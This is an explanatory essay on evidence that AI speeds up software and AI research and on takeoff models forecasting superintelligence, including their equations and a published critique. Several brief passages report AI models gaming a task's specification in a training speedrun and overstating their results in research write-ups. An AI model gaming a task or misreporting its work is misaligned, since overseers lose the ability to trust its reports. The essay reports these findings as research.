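Software companies now have a fair amount of evidence about what happens when code takes much less work to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. From January to April 2025, before the order, the average active developer made 21.2 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 people active in both periods made 2.15 times as many, so the increase did not come from replacing slow developers with fast ones.

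The company's order made little difference by itself. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records, output rose when developers adopted AI and rose further the more they used it. The share of changes the company later reversed did not increase, so the extra code was probably not much worse than before. But pull requests are an awkward measure of output here, because the order set a target for them, and developers can partly meet it by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

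The extra code also had to pass through human reviewers. In the same study, the average review took about 12 percent longer for developers who had adopted AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for the same problem in AI research, using public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 points lower, but this gap disappeared once the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. For people who run many agents at once, human review of their changes fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Their changes got less review than other people's even before such agents were common, so the agents explain only part of the difference.

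Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Under Amdahl's law, a 180 percent gain in coding would produce a 30 percent gain in releases if coding took up 36 percent of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56 percent. This is a rough estimate, because 180 percent was the top of a range and more coding activity doesn't mean that each piece of coding took less time.

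Anyone who knew about bottlenecks could have predicted that releases would grow more slowly than code, but probably not the 30 percent figure. It's less clear how far the result applies to AI research. A software company has to find customers and decide what they want, while a research team can use a better training method as soon as it works. AI companies can also have AIs do the checking. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* in May that the vast majority of people he met at the leading companies coded entirely through AI systems, and increasingly used them to write tests and check code as well. Having AIs check the code removes the queue for human reviewers, but gives up some of the protection that human review provides.

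### Agents as AI researchers

Agents already do well at AI research when the goal is to improve a single number. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) tested three models in a small contest to train a neural network to recognise images with 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a new record. It also did the most specification gaming, which means following the literal wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

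Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar contest without internet access so that the agents couldn't copy published solutions. It found large differences between models at every stage, from choosing experiments to interpreting noisy results. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and every winning technique resembled something already in the literature.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). People had recently invented a better training method, and Epoch asked two models that had never seen it to invent one as good. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores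 are weaker evidence about invention.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on, so the agents could not look up the answers and the original researchers could judge the resulting papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A repeat with a different model and different supporting software failed in the same ways. The study came from a Princeton evaluation project. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the study's coauthors wrote down their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that the outcome was obvious.

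Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and the models in these tests are now several months old. Still, the results fit the distinction between coding and research taste. Agents could build and run nearly anything asked of them, but they were poor at finding an idea worth building and at judging whether it had worked. This weakness may not last, because the models in the mathematics results did find new ideas, or at least new combinations of old ones, once they had a clear question and a reliable way to check the answer.

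### Is AI research already going faster?

A company's agents could fail such tests and still speed up its research, because its staff supply the research judgment. Evidence from inside the companies is mixed.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, the lab's internal index of model capability rose at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the lab credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

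In an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. Both statements might be true, since Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind, or AI's help may have offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, keeping the trend steady. But the October report deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it is based on measurements rather than an executive's impression.

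At OpenAI, however, pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated the change from the record of loss that OpenAI published in November. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest that the decline should have slowed.

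A sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that AI made research seven times faster, because better data, more computing power or a few good human ideas could account for some of the change. Nobody can measure AI's effect on research speed directly, because there is no second OpenAI that did the same year's work without AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026) reports that the tokens generated per OpenAI researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but this measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much they get done.

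Two leading companies give different answers about how much AI speeds up research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led Lifland and colleagues to estimate a 1.7-fold pace, falls between them. A forecaster who correctly predicted in 2025 that AI would write most of the code at these companies by late 2026 would still not have known whether research would speed up a lot or hardly at all.

### What another agent adds

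Some of the clearest evidence on how much each additional copy of a model contributes comes from giving one model many attempts at the same problem. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024), a model fixed 15.9 percent of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each, and 56 percent with 250 attempts at each, when only one of those attempts had to succeed. If every bug had been equally hard and every attempt independent, 20 attempts at each would have fixed 97 percent. But the model failed on some bugs nearly every time, and more copies helped little with those.

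These figures also depend on having a way to pick out the right answer. Software bugs come with tests that do this automatically. Brown and colleagues found that without such a check, the usual ways of choosing among answers, such as majority vote, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

Agents that cooperate can divide a job, but keeping each other informed takes effort. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of small team in 180 set-ups, with the same tools and token budget. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81 percent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent. Teams also tended to help less, or make results worse, when a single agent already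 succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

A fixed budget is a severe test, because a company that builds the fleet would add tokens along with agents. But it shows that the same number of extra agents can help a lot or get in the way, depending on how well the job can be divided. Predicting what 50,000 agents would add to AI research therefore requires knowing how much of that research can be divided. Agents can easily split up 100 separate experiments, but the work of deciding what the last experiment means for the next one is hard to divide.

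The copies' similarity is a further limit. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with settings that encourage variety. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river or a weaver. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Copies of a single model would probably agree even more often than these different models, many of which came from different companies.

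A good manager can get copies to think differently from one another. OpenAI did this with Navier–Stokes by giving groups opposite goals and encouraging them to try different approaches. Its account doesn't include a result for a smaller team on the same problem, so outsiders can't tell whether 1,000 agents would have been enough or the other 9,000 were essential. The Euler proof needed only about 100 agents, and most of the October results needed one. The evidence so far suggests that a better model mattered at least as much as a bigger team.

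### A workforce with marked answers and human managers

Mathematics suits large numbers of agents unusually well. A computer can check a finished proof, so a company can let thousands of attempts fail and keep the few that succeed. Checking the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours and needed no new discovery. People still have to confirm that the computer checked the right statement, but this is much easier than following a 199-page proof. Leech and colleagues, writing four days after the release, noted that nobody had yet done this for the October proofs.

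In AI research, testing an idea often means training a model and interpreting a noisy result, so each failure uses chip time that another experiment could have used. If the fleet tried 4,000 ideas and 9 percent worked, the chip time spent on the other 91 percent might determine how fast the fleet could make progress.

People also directed the agents more than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, noticed what the Euler result meant, reassigned the agents and spread the best ideas among the groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by the company's mathematicians. The staff were helping with research taste. The fleet as defined might also get this help from its remaining human staff, but they would have far more work to direct.

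AI companies are already handing over some of that direction. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model from a fairly vague prompt. It also cites Anthropic as saying that its staff now make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, while Claude handles the incremental work between major changes of approach. But counting decisions can be misleading, because a few matter far more than the rest. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, but OpenAI's staff chose that problem after the Euler proof.

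## How do takeoff models carry the forecast on to superintelligence?

To get from a research speed-up of 5 to a date for superintelligence, a takeoff model needs estimates of how much research separates superintelligence from the superhuman coder and how the speed-up grows as the AIs improve. Most takeoff models concentrate on software, because a company can put a better algorithm into its next AI almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

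### Human years

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step from one milestone to the next would take the company's researchers with no help from AI, no new hires and no additional computing power. They then divided that time by the research speed-up, which rises during the step.

They guess that people would need 4 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. The speed-up is 5 at the start of this step and 25 at the end. At a constant 5 the step would take 0.8 years, and at a constant 25 it would take 0.16. In between, the speed-up rises exponentially, so equal amounts of progress multiply it by equal factors, and halfway through the work it has reached √(5 × 25), or about 11. The first two human years of work then take 0.27 calendar years and the last two take 0.12, which makes 0.40 in all, or a little under five months. In general, if a step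 needs H human years and the speed-up rises from a to b, the time in calendar years is

(H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

The published median for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is 0.3 years. The median would be higher, but Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the step takes no time.

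"Exponentially" could also mean that the speed-up grows by the same percentage every day. The time would then be H × ln(b/a) / (b − a), which for this step is 4 × ln 5 / 20 = 0.32 years, also close to the published median. But this version gives only 0.19 and 0.11 years for the next two steps, and the published medians are 0.3 and 0.16. The formula above reproduces both:

| Step | Human years (80 percent interval) | Speed-up, start to end | Calendar years from the formula | Published median |
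|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15 percent chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The last step would take people the longest, but it takes the AIs about eight weeks. The work grows roughly fivefold with each step, while the average speed-up grows faster, from about 10x to 64x to 590x.

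The published medians for the three steps add up to about nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is thirteen months after the superhuman coder. Medians of lopsided distributions don't generally add up to the median of the total. Here, either of the last two steps could take decades, and the other steps can't offset that because no step can take less than zero time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch about the first two steps. Four of them gave a combined estimate of 0.55 years for the first. Three gave an estimate of one year for the second, more than three times the simulation's median.

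### Where the human years come from

The 4-year estimate for the first step combines several cases. Besides the 15 percent chance that there is no gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 25 percent chance that the coder only lacks the right practice, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, and that providing this practice needs no more computing power than training the coder did. People would then need about 2 years to close the gap. They give a 30 percent chance that the practice would need much more computing power. People would then have to reduce that need with better algorithms, which would take about 5 years. The remaining 30 percent is for a scientific obstacle. For example, good research might require learning from far fewer examples than current methods need. They guess about 5 years for this too, because AI researchers have overcome many such obstacles in the past decade.

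The forecasters derived the 19 years by assuming that research has diminishing returns, so each doubling of all the AI research done so far multiplies the AIs' research ability by a fixed amount. They estimate that when an AI first matches the company's median researcher, the stock of past research will be 10 years' worth at the 2025 pace. Matching the company's best researcher takes another 5 years' worth, which increases the stock by a factor of 1.5. A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as being twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median. The stock therefore has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which takes 19 years at the 2025 pace.

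The median estimate puts superintelligence a further one and a half jumps of that size away. The same arithmetic gives about 80 years, and the simulation, which draws each input at random, has a median of 95. The upper end is a million years because the uncertain quantities are exponents. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is probably too high, though they find it conceivable that progress without new chips would slow dramatically.

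They estimated the later speed-ups in much the same way, starting from their friends' estimate that a company moves 3.25 times as fast with the best researchers' taste as with median taste. Two gaps of that size multiply the speed-up by about 10, raising it from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, they lowered the next multiplier from 18 to 8 because they expected diminishing returns.

So the figures for the last two steps are mostly extrapolations from the difference between a median researcher and an excellent one. No one will ever check the 95-year figure, because no company will do AI research without AI for that long. The simulation also varied the human years but kept the speed-ups fixed, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about the speed-ups. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this among what they had no time to model.

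### The feedback loop in one equation

The human-years method sets the speed-up at each milestone by hand. In a simpler kind of model, the speed-up follows from the research itself.

Let R be the research stock, meaning all the useful AI research done so far. Let r, the returns parameter, be the number of doublings in AI research ability that come from each doubling of the stock. Ability is then proportional to R^r. Once AIs do all the research, their ability determines how fast the stock grows, and with suitable units

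dR/dt = R^r

The left side is the research added per unit of time. If a fixed number of people did the work instead, they would add about the same amount every year, so the right side would be constant.

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of ability takes more research than the one before. Suppose ability doubles each time the total amount of research doubles (r = 1). If 10 years' worth of research has been done so far, the next doubling of ability takes 10 more years' worth, and the one after that takes 20. But AIs that are twice as able also do research twice as fast. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from past data that this feedback could overcome the diminishing returns.

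The equation shows when it would. For ability to double, the stock has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, while the AIs work twice as fast as they did at the same point in the last one. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of successive doubling times:

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the ratio is 1 and ability grows at a steady exponential rate. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows unless the company gets more chips. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. This is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips.

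Suppose r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Nothing real can double infinitely many times, so modellers add a limit to how good AIs can get, or let r fall as AIs approach the limit.

The equation also treats all research labour as interchangeable. A million AI researchers working side by side count as much as a thousand working a thousand times faster, even though someone has to divide the work and combine the results. A July 2026 report featured in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on working in parallel could delay a runaway acceleration even after AIs do all the research.

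Estimates of r for the AI 2027 model range from 1.6 to 4 because the model's speed-ups don't follow a single equation throughout. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated about 4 for the step from the median to the best researcher, where 0.6 doublings of the stock bring a fivefold speed-up. The AI Futures Project later gave values of 2.77 and 1.56, which roughly fit the last two steps, where 1.2 doublings of the stock make research ten times faster and 1.9 more make it another eight times faster. With those later values, each doubling of the speed-up takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

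### Coding, taste and chips in one model

The AI Futures Model, which replaced both the timelines and takeoff models of AI 2027 in December 2025, treats coding, research taste and computing power separately. It uses the same equations from the present day to superintelligence, but its makers divide that period into three stages.

The first stage of the forecast ends with the automated coder. The original version predicted its arrival from the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's measurements show the time horizon growing roughly exponentially. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding.

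A simple version of the coding method extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median guess in August 2026 was that the speedup factor was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The full model also lets AI's help with research change the pace of the trend.

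In the second stage, AIs come to match the best human researcher's taste. The number of experiments the company can run depends on its coding labour and its computing power. The model treats the two as weak complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so the supply of chips eventually limits how many experiments it can run. Having a hundred times as many coders working in parallel helps only about as much as making the same coders ten times faster.

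The model then multiplies the volume of experiments by research taste to get research effort. More effort makes software more efficient, so the same chips produce more capable AIs, which have better taste and write code more efficiently. The company's taste improves slowly at first, while AIs replace only its weakest researchers, and faster once AIs are better than all of them.

The third stage begins when people no longer contribute. By then coding is so plentiful that more of it hardly matters, so the feedback has to come mainly from taste. Taste alone can accelerate progress only if each improvement in software raises taste by more than it makes further improvements harder to find.

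In the median case, the AIs' research taste improves slightly too slowly to keep software progress at a constant pace. Each doubling of software efficiency raises their taste by 19 percent, but the next doubling needs 24 percent more research effort, so it takes about 5 percent longer. Taste takes about four such doublings to double, and the delays compound, so each doubling of the speed-up takes 20 percent longer than the last. This is the ratio 2^(1/r − 1) again, with r at about 0.79.

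The inputs are so uncertain that the results vary widely around the median. The model draws the inputs at random thousands of times, and successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations. In 17 percent, the acceleration is at least as strong as in the AI 2027 model. That share rises to 35 percent among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, because the inputs that lead to an early arrival also tend to speed up later progress.

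The new model is less aggressive than the old one mainly because its makers assumed that AIs improve more slowly at research taste. They had no long record of AI taste to extrapolate, so they looked at how quickly AIs had gone from weak to expert human performance on other measures and assumed that taste would improve at a similar pace.

### What the new model predicts

Even if taste alone can't accelerate progress, takeoff continues, because the company keeps getting more chips and better coding still helps a little. With Lifland's inputs, the December version gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within one year and a 43 percent chance within three. The median simulation takes about five years. The model also gives a 38 percent chance that the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence will be as short as the AI 2027 model's median. Taste alone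 also accelerates progress in 38 percent of simulations, but the match is a coincidence.

Very slow takeoffs also became less common in the new model, because a company that runs out of software improvements can keep progressing by buying more chips. The AI 2027 model had assumed that the supply of chips never grows, so such a company could be stuck for a century.

Lifland adjusted these results, raising the chance of a takeoff within one year from 26 to 30 percent, and within three years from 43 to 60 percent. The model doesn't include AIs that design chips, run chip factories or expand the wider economy, all of which could matter within a few years. It also doesn't let companies switch to research that needs fewer experiments once labour is plentiful. Kokotajlo trusted the model less for the speed of takeoff than for the date of the automated coder. He expected arguments about how to model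 takeoff to matter more than new evidence about the inputs.

In the original version, AIs became more capable as soon as researchers made a discovery. In practice, a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method, and a large training run takes time. In the August version, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead simulate the leading company's training runs, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs rarer.

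Halstead also adjusted the results by hand. In a quarter of the simulations, he set a minimum takeoff length of six months, in case real research has delays that the equations omit. He then capped takeoff at two, five or ten years in some simulations and set no maximum in others, because the model leaves out automated chip-making and so probably overestimates how long progress could stall. These limits are plausible, but they rest on Halstead's judgement about the model's errors rather than on its equations.

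By August there was also a little direct evidence about AI taste. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research questions whose answers can be checked. Partly because of this work, Lifland made his assumptions about AI taste slightly more optimistic. The result may not extend to the harder task of thinking up a new line of research, which agents did badly in the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues.

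### Counting progress in workers

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Forethought, 2025) addresses the same question, starting from the point where AI can do all AI research. Its model has three main inputs: how much full automation speeds up software progress at first, the returns parameter r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. It does not use research taste or a series of milestones. Davidson and Houlden phase in the speed-up because AIs will already be doing much of the work before they can do all of it.

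They express the result in years of ordinary progress. They think it about 60 percent likely that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 percent likely that it would compress more than ten. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who described the work before its publication, reported a 50 percent chance for three years. They equated three years of progress with having 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power for training. This unit avoids having to estimate how much research lies between one milestone and the next, but someone who wants a date for superintelligence still has to decide how many years of ordinary progress away it is.

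Davidson's central value for r was 1.2, which would make each doubling about 11 percent shorter than the last. It can't be compared directly with the 4 in AI 2027, because a doubling means something different in each. Davidson and Houlden convert software progress into a number of parallel workers, so better algorithms that let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips count as one doubling. In AI 2027, a doubling means that research goes twice as fast, which usually takes more than twice as many workers.

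They also disagree about how to measure past progress. Davidson mainly measures efficiency, such as how much less computing power 2025 algorithms need to match a 2015 AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the number could be far larger if we instead measure how much more computing power 2015 algorithms would need to match a 2025 AI. In their chess example, Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs, because extra study can't make up for a worse method.

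Davidson doubles the estimate of r to allow for this. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a factor of 2 is too small, but concede that the larger quantity is harder to measure. They estimate it by intuition, so their higher r is a judgement about how much new methods matter, with little data behind it.

Others expect hardly any acceleration. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe an argument by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, that r is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for the need for experiments and data. Even if r started above 1, Erdil and Barnett expect it would fall below 1 before software became ten times more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that r would probably stay well above 1. But the median case of their own later model is closer to Erdil and Barnett's view, at least for acceleration through taste alone.

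### Fitting the model to late 2026

The newest version of the forecast, from November 10, 2026, follows METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model's equations and input ranges, but discarded every simulation in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The remaining simulations show what the model predicts if METR is right about the present.

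The forecasters' median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The predicted date moved later when they also required a speed-up of about 1.2 in May 2026, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than in most of the simulations that had passed the first test. A simpler calculation extends the recent growth in research taste in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. This is later partly because the calculation assumes that AI won't speed up research any further.

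The forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AIs better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress. They also cite a toy model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if software progress accelerates by itself.

Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it works best when the surprise is small. This surprise was so large that the new forecast comes from combinations of inputs that the forecasters had considered unlikely three months earlier. If the model failed to predict the acceleration because an equation is wrong, the remaining simulations match the present for the wrong reason and may soon become inaccurate again. Lifland and colleagues checked both the inputs and the equations for the mistake and reached no strong conclusion.

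### From AI research to everything else

All these equations describe how good AIs become at AI research. Superintelligence also requires them to surpass people at law, medicine, persuasion and nearly every other kind of mental work, so the forecasters need a way to estimate those abilities from skill at AI research.

AI 2027 relies on a single guess for the step from AI research skill to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that an AI with superb research skills would transfer many of them to other fields, especially if it practised on tasks meant to teach general skills. They estimate that the extra work would be about half of what it takes to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. The AI Futures Project calls the equivalent step in its newer model "very rough."

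If skills transfer less well than that, a company could have an AI that is superb at improving AI but mediocre at other work, such as running a business or treating patients. It could presumably use that AI to build a better one, but in fields where feedback comes from the physical world or other people, practice might take far longer than the equations allow.

The speed-up also becomes hard to interpret as AIs approach superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AIs eventually to make discoveries that people would never have made, however long they worked. The speed-up for such a discovery is infinite, and they say they aren't sure how to handle that. They suggest treating a very large speed-up as a kind of average over fields where people would have been slow and fields where people would have failed.

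## How far do the answers depend on guesses?

In the growth equation, dR/dt = R^r, small differences in the returns parameter r soon become enormous. Let the stock of research, R, start at 1, and let one unit of time be how long the AIs would need to double that stock at their starting speed. The equation then gives these values for R:

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
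| 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

None of these values of r is extreme. The AI Futures Model's median case has an r of about 0.79, and Davidson's central estimate was 1.2, although the two count doublings differently.

The effect on dates is smaller but still large. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, when the superhuman AI researcher arrives, the stock is about 15 years' worth of research and the AIs work 25 times as fast as people, so one unit of time in the growth equation is 15/25 = 0.6 years. The speed-up then has to rise 80-fold, from 25 to 2,000, to reach superintelligence. An A-fold rise takes (A^((1 − r)/r) − 1)/(1 − r) units of time, or ln A if r is 1. The 80-fold rise therefore takes 6 years if r is 0.8, 2.6 years if r is 1, 1.6 years if r is 1.2, and about six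 months if r is 2. The published medians for these steps add up to five and a half months, so AI 2027's fast takeoff needs an r well above 1.

Growth has limits because a fixed stock of chips can do only so many calculations a day, experiments take time, and even the best possible algorithm needs some computing power. But nobody knows where these limits are. By default, Epoch AI's GATE model caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level. Davidson's 2023 model allows a trillionfold improvement. Kokotajlo and Lifland think 10,000 is far too low, but they compare themselves to a caveman who has waded into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

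### Why the past says so little about r

At time 0.5, the outer two curves are within 3 percent of the middle one, and the errors in estimates of AI progress are much too large to tell them apart. Data from before takeoff help even less, because people were doing nearly all the research then and the AIs' ability hardly affected its speed.

We can estimate roughly from the past how quickly research gets harder, and the AI Futures Project does this by starting its simulations in the 2010s. But r also depends on how quickly AIs improve at research taste. Lifland said on AXRP that this was the most important input for a fast takeoff and that essentially nobody had studied it, at least in public.

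The forecasters' best guesses are close to the point where progress would speed up instead of slowing down. In the median case, progress slows because each doubling of software efficiency raises the AIs' taste by only 19 percent. If taste rose by 25 percent instead, progress would accelerate. The forecasters disagree by about that much. In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, the median estimates of the rate at which taste improves, in the model's units, are 2.3 for Lifland, 2.69 for Halstead and 3 for Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's rate is 30 percent higher than Lifland's, which is enough to turn 19 percent into 25.

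### From 2.4 years to a million

AI 2027 gave extremely wide ranges for its last two steps. The step to a superintelligent AI researcher ranged from 2.3 to 380 human years, and the step from there to superintelligence ranged from 2.4 to 1,000,000 human years. Even with the AIs doing the work, the first could take from two weeks to 56 years, and the second from four days to more than a century. These ranges are largely why the interval for superintelligence stretched from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

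Much of this width comes from one guess. The 5 years that Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for getting from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's had a range of 1 to 25. If that time is x, and the stock of research starts at 10 years' worth, the step to a superintelligent AI researcher takes

(10 + x) × ((10 + x)/10)² − (10 + x) years

The result is 2.3 years if x is 1, 19 years if x is 5, and 394 years if x is 25. A 25-fold range in the guess for x produces a 170-fold range in the result.

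The last step makes this worse because its length is also a guess. It ranges from 0.3 to 7.5 jumps of the previous size, with a median of 1.5. If x is 25, people would need about 18,000 years for a step of 1.5 jumps and about 62 billion years for a step of 7.5. The simulation seldom draws such high values for both x and the step's length, so the upper end of its interval is a million years.

Other people gave much narrower ranges for the same quantities. Three professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who assumed that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, thought people would need between 1.75 and 27 years for one step. The simulation's range for that step was 2.3 to 380 years.

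The simulation also leaves out uncertainty about the speed-ups, which it treats as fixed. If the superhuman AI researcher made research 10 times faster instead of 25, and the later speed-ups shrank in proportion, the last two steps would take 14 months in the median case instead of five and a half. With the rejected speed-up of 417, they would take ten days.

Forecasters could fix this by giving the speed-ups ranges too. Drawing inputs at random handles uncertainty about their values well. But every run of the simulation uses the same equations, so a million runs can't show whether the equations have the right form or leave out something important.

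### A curve that had to reach infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the equations AI 2027 used to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. The critique did not cover takeoff.

One of the two methods behind that date extended METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at a nanosecond or at 15 minutes.

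The date depends heavily on the 10 percent figure. With 5 percent, the curve takes 90 months to reach infinity, and with 15 percent it takes 30. Yet the original forecast gave no range for this figure. Lifland later said on AXRP that the team had set it crudely, to a value that seemed roughly reasonable.

titotal also showed that other curves fit the same data. METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers and each growing faster than exponentially, and could see hardly any difference in how well they fitted. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a few months. By making different assumptions about which data points to trust, titotal drew six curves in all. On the fastest, the superhuman coder was less than a year away, and on the slowest it never came.

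Another test was to run the forecast backwards. Its equation for how much AI helps research implied that progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic, one of the two forecasters, had guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent.

The forecasters preferred their other method. It estimated when AIs would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added time for the gaps between such tests and real work. titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement, not the curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores.

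### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and should ideally have included some uncertainty. A revised version, put online shortly before the critique, already gave a range for the 10 percent. He also agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not show a typical run of the model. He withdrew one argument for the accelerating curve and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. They had also not made clear that they adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement.

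Lifland defended an accelerating curve with two arguments. He argued that an AI that can do a task that takes a person 100 years already has most of the skills for a 1,000-year task, so that step should be easier than going from one day to ten. He also argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in a sense, an infinite time horizon. titotal doubted both arguments, partly because the AIs of the time learned from examples and there are far fewer examples of very long tasks. Lifland found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than his own, but both were relying on intuition.

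Lifland said that more testing against data would be welcome, but that nobody could yet test a model that included every factor he thought important. He also strongly favoured adjusting inputs by judgement. He added that even someone who rejected the accelerating curve should give a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a chance of more than 10 percent. The revised models gave 25 to 40 percent, so the disputed curve could account for more than half of the probability.

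Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move his median much, but later added that it might. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), in July 2025 he moved his median date for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. On AXRP he also credited Peter Johnson, who had found problems in the model before titotal did.

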